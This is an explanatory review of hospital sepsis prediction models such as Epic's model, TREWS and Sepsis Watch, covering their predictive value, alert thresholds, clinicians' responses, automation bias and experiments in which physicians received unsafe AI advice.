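The likelihood ratio corrects for a different rate of sepsis only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they often don't. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to mid-2022. The original Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. Very sick patients without sepsis probably have many of the same abnormal readings as patients with it.

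Epic's updated model, released in 2022, uses decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard version on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area without showing the scores to staff. The study used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

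| Age | Patients with sepsis | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 99.2% | 22.9% |
| 34–69 | 2.7% | 91.1% | 15.6% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.8% | 13.7% |
| All | 3.3% | 87.6% | 14.5% |

Alerts were less reliable for older patients because the model also flagged about a third of those who did not have sepsis. This outweighed the effect of sepsis being ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, which on its own would have made alerts more reliable. A hospital that used the overall sensitivity (62%) and specificity and adjusted only for the higher rate of sepsis would expect a predictive value of 27% in the oldest group, twice the real figure. Separate figures for the emergency department, the wards and intensive care are therefore more useful than one figure for a whole hospital.

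*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of the updated model. It covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained the model on their own patients. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original model at the same sites. Oregon Health & Science University's rate of false alerts among patients without sepsis was twice Emory Healthcare's, but sepsis was nearly twice as common among its patients, so the two had almost the same predictive value, 26% and 25%.

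The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so the score is not a percentage risk. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) also note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. They ran a retrained version of the model silently on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. At the threshold that caught 60% of cases, its positive predictive value was 20%, and no threshold raised that above 50%.

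Two features of the four-system study make the model look more accurate than it would to staff. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before there was a usable score. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. The model was also sending live alerts, and the study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics. A false alert that prompted a doctor to order both could therefore help to make itself count as true. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the update. But the hospitals had previously used alerts from the original model, which could have had the same effect.

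### Sepsis during the stay or within hours

A predictive value also depends on how long researchers wait for sepsis to appear. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied the original model in two emergency departments in Houston, Texas. The model sent alerts in 7,183 encounters. Sepsis began within six hours of the alert in 550 of them, a predictive value of 7.6%. Counting sepsis at any time during the encounter raises the total to 2,253 (31.4%). But in half of those cases the alert came after sepsis had begun, so the higher figure overstates how useful the alerts were as warnings.

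Counting alerts rather than patients also changes the predictive value. Tuttle and colleagues' 14.5% counts each patient once, even if the score crosses the threshold many times. When they checked the scores every hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the predictive value fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one instead of six. Similarly, Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours, but only four to eight to find one who developed it at any later time in the stay.

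A nurse deciding whether to go straight to the bedside needs to know the chance of sepsis in the next few hours. The chance over the whole stay is more useful for deciding whom to put on a list for closer observation. Vendors and hospitals should state which figure they are quoting.

### Models that learn from clinicians' suspicion

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, antibiotics or a lactate test, which can show that organs are short of blood flow. These orders enter the record, and a model can learn that patients with such orders often turn out to have sepsis. Its alert may then reflect the doctor's own suspicion.

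Kamran and colleagues tested this on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They measured the original model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
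| Only those before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 5% in the last row is the same as the overall rate of sepsis, so an alert from the original model before clinicians acted gave no information about the patient's risk. This affected most cases, because clinicians had placed an order before the patient met the sepsis criteria in 85% of hospitalizations with sepsis.

The model's use of orders explains only part of the drop. Earlier scores are also based on less data, and sepsis is harder to recognise at that stage. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they removed the scores that came after the first order. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, and the extra drop is better evidence of reliance on clinicians than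 the whole drop.

In response, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the model had seen 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and had given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Dutta and colleagues trace the 44% figure to a before-and-after study with a high potential for bias, partly because it identified sepsis from billing codes. Outcomes could also improve without accurate early prediction, for example if repeated alerts make staff act faster on suspicions they already have.

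*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from data leakage, in which a test uses information that did not exist at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code. A culture order is already in the record when the model makes its prediction, so a check for leakage won't detect the problem. But patients whom nobody suspects of having sepsis won't have a culture order, and an early warning is meant to help those patients. To show how much such data can reveal, the paper cites work on about 42.9 million hospitalizations, in which models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no vital signs or laboratory results, came close to the published accuracy of models that used the full record.

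The updated Epic model seems to depend on clinicians much less. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Dutta and colleagues tested their model against the definition of sepsis on which they had trained it. They found no drop when they stopped at the first culture or antibiotic order, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order. That fall is hard to interpret because a measure of precision rose at the same time. Yang and colleagues note that removing scores also changes which patients remain and how many of them have sepsis. They add that suspicion can affect the record before anyone places an order, for example when a worried nurse measures vital signs more often.

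Anyone answering an alert risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor examines a patient, estimates a 30% chance of sepsis and orders a blood culture, and then an alert fires. If the alert has a likelihood ratio of 5, it would raise the estimate to 68%. But if the score rose only because the doctor ordered the culture, the doctor has learned nothing new and the estimate should stay at 30%.

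### When the alert rests on a false reading

An alert caused only by a false reading carries no information about sepsis if the fault had nothing to do with the patient's health. The patient's risk is then the same as it was before the alert. It is not zero, because patients with loose electrodes can also have sepsis. The table compares two models in a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
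|---|---|---|
| Risk before the alert | 7% | 7% |
| Risk after an alert based on correct readings | 12% | 50% |
| Risk once staff find that only a fault caused the alert | 7% | 7% |
| Risk before anyone checks, if faults cause three in ten alerts | 10.5% | 37% |

The weaker model matches the original Epic model at Michigan. The stronger one is about as accurate as the updated model was at MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. The predictive value there was 20%, because sepsis was much rarer, at 1.8% of patients. With the weaker model, an undetected fault makes the risk look 5 percentage points too high, which might not change anyone's decision. With the stronger model, the error is 43 points, and a doctor might treat a patient at 50% but only watch one at 7%. An undetected fault is more dangerous with a better model because staff have more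 reason to act on its alerts.

The last row combines the two kinds of alert. For the stronger model, 70% of alerts carry a 50% risk of sepsis and 30% carry a 7% risk, which averages 37%. The 30% share comes from the Pittsburgh study of vital-sign alerts and is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the share for sepsis alerts. A published predictive value already includes any false readings at the hospital where researchers measured it, so another hospital should lower the figure only if its own monitors produce more faults.

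The 7% is an average too. A patient on chemotherapy who has a fever had a higher risk before the electrode came loose, and still has it after a nurse replaces the electrode. If staff correct the reading and the new score falls below the threshold, the patient joins those the model does not flag, whose risk is slightly lower than the starting figure. At Michigan it was 5.4%, compared with 6.6%.

The calculation also changes if sick patients produce more artefact. Confused, shivering or breathless patients may pull at wires and dislodge sensors. If patients with sepsis were twice as likely as others to produce a false reading, the fault itself would double the odds of sepsis, and the risk would be 13% instead of 7%, slightly higher than after a genuine alert from the weaker model. The factor of two is invented, and the effect could go the other way. The patient in San Francisco whose ECG falsely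 showed a dangerous rhythm, for example, was probably well enough to brush their teeth. Staff should therefore ask why the sensor failed, because an electrode that a newly confused patient pulled off is more worrying than one that came loose during a walk to the bathroom.

### Choosing a threshold when staff are limited

A threshold that catches more sepsis on paper can find less of it in practice if staff can't answer all the alerts. Dutta and colleagues' figures show how this happens. Averaged over the nine hospitals and the 168 days of the study, they work out to roughly these numbers for each hospital each day:

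| Threshold | Patients flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis | Missed patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 9 (catches 82%) | 28 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Higher score (catches 60%) | 12 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

If a team can assess 28 patients a day, the lower threshold is better, because the team will see 3.2 patients with sepsis instead of 2.3. If it can assess only 12, it can see everyone flagged at the higher threshold and will still find 2.3. At the lower threshold it would see only 12 of the 28 flagged patients, and if it saw them in the order they were flagged, about 1.4 would have sepsis. The team could avoid some of this loss by seeing the patients with the highest scores first, but alerts arrive throughout the day, so it can't rank all the patients in the morning.

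Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, also account for staff ignoring some alerts and assessing some patients without one. In their example, 100 people each have a 10% chance of receiving attention without an alert and a 60% chance with one, and the service has room for 20. If the system flags the 10 people at highest risk, only 15 people are likely to come forward and five places go unused. Flagging the top 20 fills every place. Flagging the top 30 brings 25 requests, more than the service can handle, but the result is slightly better because flagged people take some places that would have gone to people at lower risk. Flagging the top 40 brings in too many lower-risk people, and the benefit disappears.

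The resulting rule is to flag at least enough patients to use the available staff time, and to flag more only while the extra alerts improve the mix of patients staff see. In simulations based on data from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, common ways of setting a sepsis threshold missed up to 40% of the true cases that the best threshold would have reached. The best model also depended on staffing. A model with an AUROC of 0.806 could reach up to 22.8% more cases than one with an AUROC of 0.826, because a hospital uses only part of the range of thresholds that the AUROC covers.

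In the example of 100 people, flagging 20, 30 or 40 gives almost the same result, while flagging 10 is much worse. But the calculation uses a 60% response rate however many alerts go out, and alert fatigue would probably lower that rate as alerts increase. A real ward should therefore be more cautious about adding alerts than the example suggests. It should also recalculate when staffing changes, since a threshold that suits a weekday team may produce too many alerts for two nurses on a Sunday night.

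Hospitals can also reduce the number of alerts by muting further ones about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false. In Tuttle and colleagues' hourly analysis, the same mute lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that early false alerts started the mute, which then silenced later alerts nearer the onset of sepsis. A false alert caused by a loose electrode at 2 a.m. could therefore block a true one at 6 a.m.

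## What clinicians do with sepsis alerts on real wards

An accurate alert changes nothing if the staff who receive it already know what it tells them. Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019) tested for this at a teaching hospital in Philadelphia, in *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*. The hospital had spent five months using a machine-learning model to predict severe sepsis and septic shock. Over six weeks in late 2016, the system sent 362 alerts about patients outside intensive care. For each alert, the researchers surveyed a nurse and a "provider" (a physician or another clinician who can prescribe) within six hours and again after 48 hours.

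| Answer within six hours | Nurses (180 replies) | Providers (107 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Found something new after responding | 24% | 13% |
| Thought the patient had sepsis | 13% | 40% |
| Did not change their view of the patient's risk | 55% | 62% |
| Said the alert changed the patient's care | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

Only about ten providers said that the alert had changed what they did. Nurses were a third as likely as providers to think the patient had sepsis, yet three times as likely to say that care had changed. The change was probably often closer observation rather than treatment. In an interim report on the same survey, *Clinician Perception of the Effectiveness of an Automated Early Warning System*, staff described benefits including more frequent monitoring and better communication within the team. Those who found the alerts unhelpful complained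 about irrelevant findings and abnormalities they already knew about.

The model had done well in earlier testing, with a likelihood ratio of 13, compared with about 2 for the original Epic model at Michigan. An alert with a ratio of 13 would raise a doctor's estimate of sepsis risk from 5% to about 41%, but not if that estimate already took the same abnormal readings into account.

The gap between nurses and providers may be smaller than it looks. Half the nurses and 30% of the providers replied, so the two groups were partly describing different patients. Only 43 nurses and 44 providers answered the second survey, too few to say much about how opinions changed. The intensive care physician Chen summarised an older survey about a different sepsis alert, which also found that clinicians were sceptical of the alerts but often acted on them. About half of respondents said the alert had changed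 the patient's care, and only about a third found it helpful.

### Confirmed and dismissed alerts at Johns Hopkins

The largest record of how clinicians respond to sepsis alerts comes from TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system that the FDA cleared in 2026. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, followed it at five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. TREWS puts an icon beside the patient's name without interrupting clinicians or requiring them to respond. A clinician who clicks on the icon can see which factors raised the score and record whether the patient has sepsis.

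TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient encounters, including 82% of those that met the researchers' criteria for sepsis. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of the flagged patients, and on 73% within three hours. Most sepsis alerts get far fewer recorded responses. Henry and colleagues cite response rates of 6% to 45% for earlier systems, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on medical algorithms, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of their Epic sepsis alerts in 2023. These figures include only responses entered in the software, so a nurse who reads an alert and goes to the patient's bed without returning to the screen is counted as not having responded.

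Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they judged and dismissed the rest. The table compares their judgements with the sepsis criteria, which the researchers applied to the records afterwards. Henry and colleagues report how many alerts clinicians confirmed and how many of the patients involved met the criteria. The figures marked "about" are calculated from their percentages.

| | Met the sepsis criteria | Did not | Total |
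|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Dismissed | about 2,200 | about 15,400 | about 17,600 |
| Total | about 7,600 | about 20,600 | 28,243 |

A clinician's judgement can be treated as a second test after the alert. About 27% of these patients met the criteria, but the share was 51% when a clinician confirmed the alert and 13% when a clinician dismissed it, so the clinicians' judgement added information. They rejected about three-quarters of the false alerts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that staff simply follow the alerts.

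Clinicians also confirmed about 5,300 alerts for patients who did not meet the criteria, but this is not a count of commission errors. Some of these patients may have had sepsis that the criteria missed, or may have received antibiotics early enough to prevent the organ failure that the criteria require. Others may have looked septic to any competent doctor even without an alert. Confirming an alert also doesn't mean that the clinician treated the patient. The dismissals are equally hard to interpret, because clinicians responding to a TREWS alert judge whether the patient has sepsis now, and some of the 2,200 may have developed it later.

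Henry and colleagues examined 2,463 patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician had judged within three hours and who later received a substantial course of antibiotics. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts, or 29%. They were more likely to dismiss an alert when the patient was younger, lacked the typical symptoms or was severely ill in other ways, or when the alert came in the evening or at night. They were less likely to do so in the emergency department or if they had recently used the system.

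Whether anyone evaluated the alert promptly depended more on the clinician than on the patient. Emergency staff and staff who had recently used the system were each about 22% more likely to do so. Units that had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours were less likely to evaluate a new one promptly, which could reflect alert fatigue or a busy day.

### Does a prompt response save lives?

Patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Part of this difference is to be expected, because a doctor who records that a patient has sepsis is about to order antibiotics, whether the alert raised the suspicion or the doctor already had it.

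Deaths also differed in a later analysis of 6,877 TREWS patients with sepsis, summarised in the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (margin of error 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. If the response caused the difference, it prevented about one death for every 30 patients. Nobody randomly assigned clinicians to answer or ignore alerts, although the commentary on medical algorithms calls this a trial that showed reduced mortality. The review warns that the two groups may still differ in ways the adjustment missed.

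This problem is called confounding, and an invented example shows how large it can be. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis trigger an alert, and how clinicians respond does not affect survival. Of these patients, 600 have a typical illness, which kills 10%, and 400 have a complex one, which kills 25%. Clinicians promptly confirm most of the typical cases and fewer of the complex ones.

| | Promptly confirmed | Deaths | Not promptly confirmed | Deaths |
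|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical illness | 480 | 48 | 120 | 12 |
| Complex illness | 160 | 40 | 240 | 60 |
| All | 640 | 88 (14%) | 360 | 72 (20%) |

Prompt confirmation seems to cut mortality by six points even though it had no effect. Researchers can adjust for complexity if it is in the record, but doctors don't write down everything that makes them hesitate. Clinicians dismissed more TREWS alerts for severely ill patients, which suggests that this omission matters. The bias could also run the other way. Clinicians also dismissed more of the alerts for patients without typical symptoms, and if those patients' illness was milder, the comparison would make a prompt response look less useful than it is.

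Researchers who make claims about both a product's adoption and its outcomes may also profit from it. Henry, senior researcher Suchi Saria and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to income from Bayesian Health, the company that licenses the technology. They disclose this, and it doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a good reason to want a comparison that leaves fewer choices to the analysts.

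A digital sepsis alert in north-west London also had encouraging results. *Digital Sepsis Alert*, a summary from ARC Northwest London, the research group that evaluated the alert, reports that in-hospital deaths among flagged patients fell by 14% in relative terms and that these patients were 35% more likely to receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour. If 10% of flagged patients would otherwise have died, that would mean 1.4 fewer deaths per 100 flagged patients. The summary doesn't report how many of the patients who got faster antibiotics turned out to have no infection, which a hospital would need to know to assess needless treatment.

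Randomising whole wards avoids much of the difficulty. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial with 60,000 adults on 45 Saudi hospital wards, in which each ward began receiving alerts based on qSOFA, the short screening rule, at a randomly chosen time. Until then the software hid the alerts from staff, as Critical Care Reviews explains. The researchers could therefore compare all the patients on wards with visible alerts against all those on wards with hidden ones, regardless of which doctor answered which alert, or why.

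### Why staff trust an alert, or don't

In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital. Most could not say how it differed from the rule-based alert it had replaced, and some wrongly believed that it checked whether each vital sign had crossed a limit. This bothered them very little. They trusted the system because they had watched it work, a colleague or department head had recommended it, or they had seen how its developers tested it.

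The clinicians interviewed described TREWS as a "second pair of eyes" and said they relied on their own judgement when they disagreed with it. They said an alert might make a doctor think of another diagnosis but did not sway the decision. This is only partly reassuring, because people may not know when an alert has swayed them. Several interviewees worried about other people, and one had seen colleagues follow a tool's instructions and stop assessing the patient.

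The hospital's version of TREWS also alerted clinicians only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, as they had requested. This shortened the warning time, but it meant that a doctor who went to the bedside could usually find evidence for or against the alert. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, some interviewees said a clinical trial, while others said seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert. The second reaction is understandable but risky, because one memorable miss doesn't show how many other dismissals were correct.

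Nurses at UC Davis Health in California had a worse experience with a simpler device. In 2023 the hospital introduced the BioButton, a small sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, on a bone marrow transplant unit. Its alerts put nurses in much the same position as a sepsis model's would. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, said in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that the alerts reported a change in vital signs without specifics, and that she often followed them up and found nothing.

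Beebe also said that managers had promoted the device as a way to detect bleeding in the brain early. The first signs of such a stroke are more likely to be slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty waking the patient, none of which a chest sensor measures. The hospital dropped the BioButton after about a year. Beebe said this was because nurses were noticing the sickest patients before the device flagged them, while the hospital said the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors. These explanations are compatible, and the hospital made sensible use of the pilot.

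Beebe wanted to know why the device had alerted her, which is probably a different question from how the model works, the one TREWS users didn't much care about. A nurse who knows that the breathing rate has gone from 16 to 30 can do a lot, starting with counting the breaths. Knowing how the software weighted that rate against 40 other inputs helps little at the bedside.

### When a nurse passes on the alert

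At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, sepsis alerts go to nurses on the rapid response team, which looks after deteriorating patients across the hospital, rather than to the doctor treating the patient. A model called Sepsis Watch estimates every hour whether each emergency patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. The nurses watch the results on a tablet from outside the emergency department. When a patient is at high risk or already meets the criteria, a nurse reads the chart and phones the emergency physician. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse follows up to check that the standard tests and treatments happen.

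Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, reports interviews with eight of these nurses and seven of the physicians. Four of the 15 had helped to develop the programme. The nurses thought the model was accurate and much better than the early warning score they had used before. The physicians trusted it less. One said that there had been no call about two patients who ended up in intensive care, and that many of the false alarms were for lung disease. Another had learned to expect a call about an hour after ordering a blood culture. Kamran and colleagues measured the same problem in the Epic model, whose alerts partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

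A nurse who reads the chart before calling can catch errors that the model can't. The nurses said they relied heavily on the emergency staff's notes and often waited for more data before they felt confident enough to call. Waiting probably filters out some brief artefacts, but it also delays the warning. Because the nurses work from screens in another part of the building, they can see a note that a patient is on dialysis but usually can't see a loose electrode.

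The calls also meant that nurses had to persuade physicians. Nurses who worked outside the emergency department and had never met the physicians felt unable to tell them to start antibiotics. They learned to mention something from the chart to show they had read it, then ask whether the physician was considering sepsis. Some physicians resented the interruption, particularly when they learned nothing new from the call. Others objected that the patient's vital signs were stable, which is a fair objection to an alert that detects sepsis but not to one that predicts it.

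One nurse recalled that early on some physicians asked whether the calls had to do with lawsuits. They worried about being sued if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. That worry gives a physician a reason to prescribe antibiotics whether or not the model is right.

*It Takes Two to Make It Right* (Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer, 2025), a study carried out with University Hospitals in Cleveland, examined how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect whether physicians comply with the sepsis process. This matters to any hospital that sends its alerts to nurses first. Compliance is an awkward measure of success, though, because a physician who gives a patient with heart failure every step of the sepsis treatment on time has complied fully, even if the treatment was wrong for that patient.

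### The dialysis patient in Henderson, Nevada

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, gave Scientific American the clearest published account of a sepsis alert leading staff towards the wrong treatment. A few years ago, Hart was helping out in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While he listened to the crew's report, a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's electronic system. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told him to take the woman to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

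When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a sign that her kidneys could not remove excess fluid. He warned that a large volume of fluid might overwhelm her circulation and end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart believes this prevented a potentially fatal complication.

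The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case. It told Scientific American that it regards AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams".

Hart's account is the only source for this story. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists this article as its only report, gives the alert's developer as unknown and uses the article's publication date because nobody has supplied the date of the incident. The charge nurse's version and the patient's later diagnosis are missing, and nobody can say for certain what the fluid would have done to her.

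There was also no faulty sensor. Her blood pressure really was low, and she may well have had sepsis, in which case the alert was correct. But the protocol did not account for her kidneys. A second measurement would have exposed an error caused by a loose electrode, but here it would only have confirmed that her blood pressure was low and made the fluid look more urgent. Hart avoided the mistake by examining her and knowing what the catheter meant.

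### Following an alert without believing it

Nothing in the story shows that the charge nurse trusted the model, though automation bias may still explain the instruction. The protocol required fluids for flagged patients, this patient was flagged, and the charge nurse's job was to keep the department moving, so someone who thought the software was useless could have given the same instruction.

Protocols have this effect because a committee decides months in advance what should follow an alert, and the nurse on duty only has to carry it out. This is usually an advantage, since it saves time and protects patients from forgetful or inexperienced staff. But a fixed set of treatments suits a population better than it suits each patient in it, as Ford (2025) notes in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*. SEP-1, the US quality measure, adds outside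 pressure because hospitals have to report how often they complete the steps. The reported figures reflect missed antibiotics but generally not needless ones.

A randomised trial tested plain reminders, with no prediction involved, in 1,377 patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. According to Physician's Weekly's *Can Real Time Alerts Improve Guideline Adherence in Sepsis Care*, the software paged physicians if a step due within three hours was still undone with an hour or less to go. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* reports that the pages made physicians significantly more likely to order and deliver the recommended care, even though they contained no evidence about the patient. Many patients had entirely negative cultures, and doctors often stopped the antibiotics early, which suggests that a good number had never needed them. The trial was too small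 to show whether the reminders affected deaths.

Rank also matters. Hart was an experienced nurse and had the evidence, but he still needed a physician to settle the matter. A newly qualified nurse might have objected once and then given the fluid. Refusing an instruction means arguing, explaining the refusal in the notes, and perhaps being blamed if the patient gets worse, while following it requires no explanation. For the same reason, staff may have to follow up alerts they distrust. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that half the alerts from its central monitoring team are false, but hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. Kaiser says that decisions remain with its care teams.

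Some TREWS users feared that regulators would go further and use such systems to enforce standard treatment even when the clinician disagrees. If that happened, teaching staff about automation bias would achieve little. Hart needed a protocol that let a nurse stop the fluid and call a doctor without defying anyone, rather than training about automation bias.

Researchers have started to vary who receives sepsis alerts. A completed trial at Columbia University, *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, compares alerts to nurses, alerts to prescribing clinicians, alerts to both and no alerts. Tundra Space's *CCAT Hospital-Onset Sepsis Systematic Detection and Structured Interventions*, planned for 3,700 patients from October 2026, sends the alert to the bedside nurse with a set of possible responses, which include declining, according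 to the trial's listing. An explicit option to decline makes refusal one of the expected answers, though it won't remove the difference in rank between a nurse and a physician.

### Why wrongly followed alerts are hard to count

Hospitals have plenty of data on alerts that staff ignore, because the software logs every alert and click, and anyone with access to the log can quickly extract the figures. In a study of short online lessons for nurses, *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention* (2025), the sepsis alert that carried the lesson fired more than 30,000 times, and staff opened the lesson 30 times.

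No log records how many patients received needless treatment because of an alert. To count such a case, a researcher has to establish that the patient did not have sepsis, that the treatment was unnecessary and that the clinician would not have given it without the alert. Even experts often disagree about the first two, and the third is a guess. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to measure over-prescription of antibiotics after TREWS alerts. Published studies therefore report many ignored alerts and very few wrongly followed ones, and would do so regardless of which was more common.

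Comparing wards makes the third problem manageable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 150 of every 1,000 patients receive antibiotics on wards where alerts are hidden and 180 do where staff can see them. The alerts then led to 30 extra courses per 1,000 patients. Reviewers who don't know which ward a patient was on can judge which of the treated patients had sepsis. If they find five more treated patients with sepsis per 1,000 on the wards with visible alerts, the other 25 extra courses went to patients without it, and nobody has to identify those 25 patients. The reviewers would need a definition of sepsis that doesn't depend on whether the patient received antibiotics.

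Even this would not show how many of the 25 began with a faulty reading. When clinicians dismiss a TREWS alert, they record that the patient does not have sepsis, so a nurse who found a loose electrode and a doctor who diagnosed heart failure make the same entry. A hospital could distinguish these cases by adding "the reading was wrong" to the reasons for dismissal, but it would still miss faulty readings that nobody noticed.

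## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice

Researchers can rarely tell from hospital records whether a clinician would have given a needless treatment without an alert. In an experiment, they can write the wrong advice themselves and count how many clinicians follow it. The results vary widely, from intensive care physicians who stopped most of the dangerous advice to radiologists who got most cases wrong when the software's advice was wrong.

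### A simulated intensive care unit in London

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive care physicians at Imperial College London. Each physician saw six simulated patients with sepsis in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher acting as the nurse. After assessing the patient, the physician chose hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed the doses an AI system supposedly recommended, and the physician could revise the prescription. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation automatically.

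The researchers had invented all the recommendations. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, whose doses were far too high or too low. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and already had high blood pressure.

The experiment had 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The figure rises to 92% if it includes cases in which they asked for a senior opinion without stopping the recommendation. The paper's abstract reports the 92% as rejections, which assumes that the senior doctor would have said no. Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

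If unsafe advice were rare, most of the recommendations that physicians stopped would be safe. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe. At the rates in this experiment, physicians would stop about 42 of those and 276 of the 950 safe ones, so 13% of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe. Stopping safe recommendations may do little harm, because the physicians' own doses for the same patient varied widely and several may have been reasonable. But a hospital can't treat a high number of overrides as proof that its staff are catching errors.

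Physicians who stopped the advice could still be influenced by it. In 46% of trials they changed their prescription after seeing the screen. The researchers measured how far each dose moved towards the recommended one, from 0 (no change) to 1 (full adoption), and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion. Junior physicians asked for one more often than senior physicians (70% versus 28%), but a second opinion protects patients only if somebody senior is available to give it.

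In one of the two unsafe scenarios, the nurse also tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it. This nurse had no authority over them, unlike the charge nurse in Henderson who told Adam Hart to give the fluid.

### Where the physicians looked

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. After unsafe advice, physicians averaged 962 fixations on the AI screen, compared with 704 after safe advice. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommended doses.

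The screen also showed four explanations: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, how it would change the predicted risk of death, which five inputs mattered most, and which past cases had influenced the system most. These received an average of 94 fixations after unsafe advice and 75 after safe advice. With so small a group, this difference could easily be due to chance, but the study doesn't rule out that physicians used the explanations a little more when the advice was dangerous. Physicians rated the explanations highly, at 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings of each type did not match how much they had looked at it, so a hospital won't learn whether staff use explanations if it only asks whether they find them useful.

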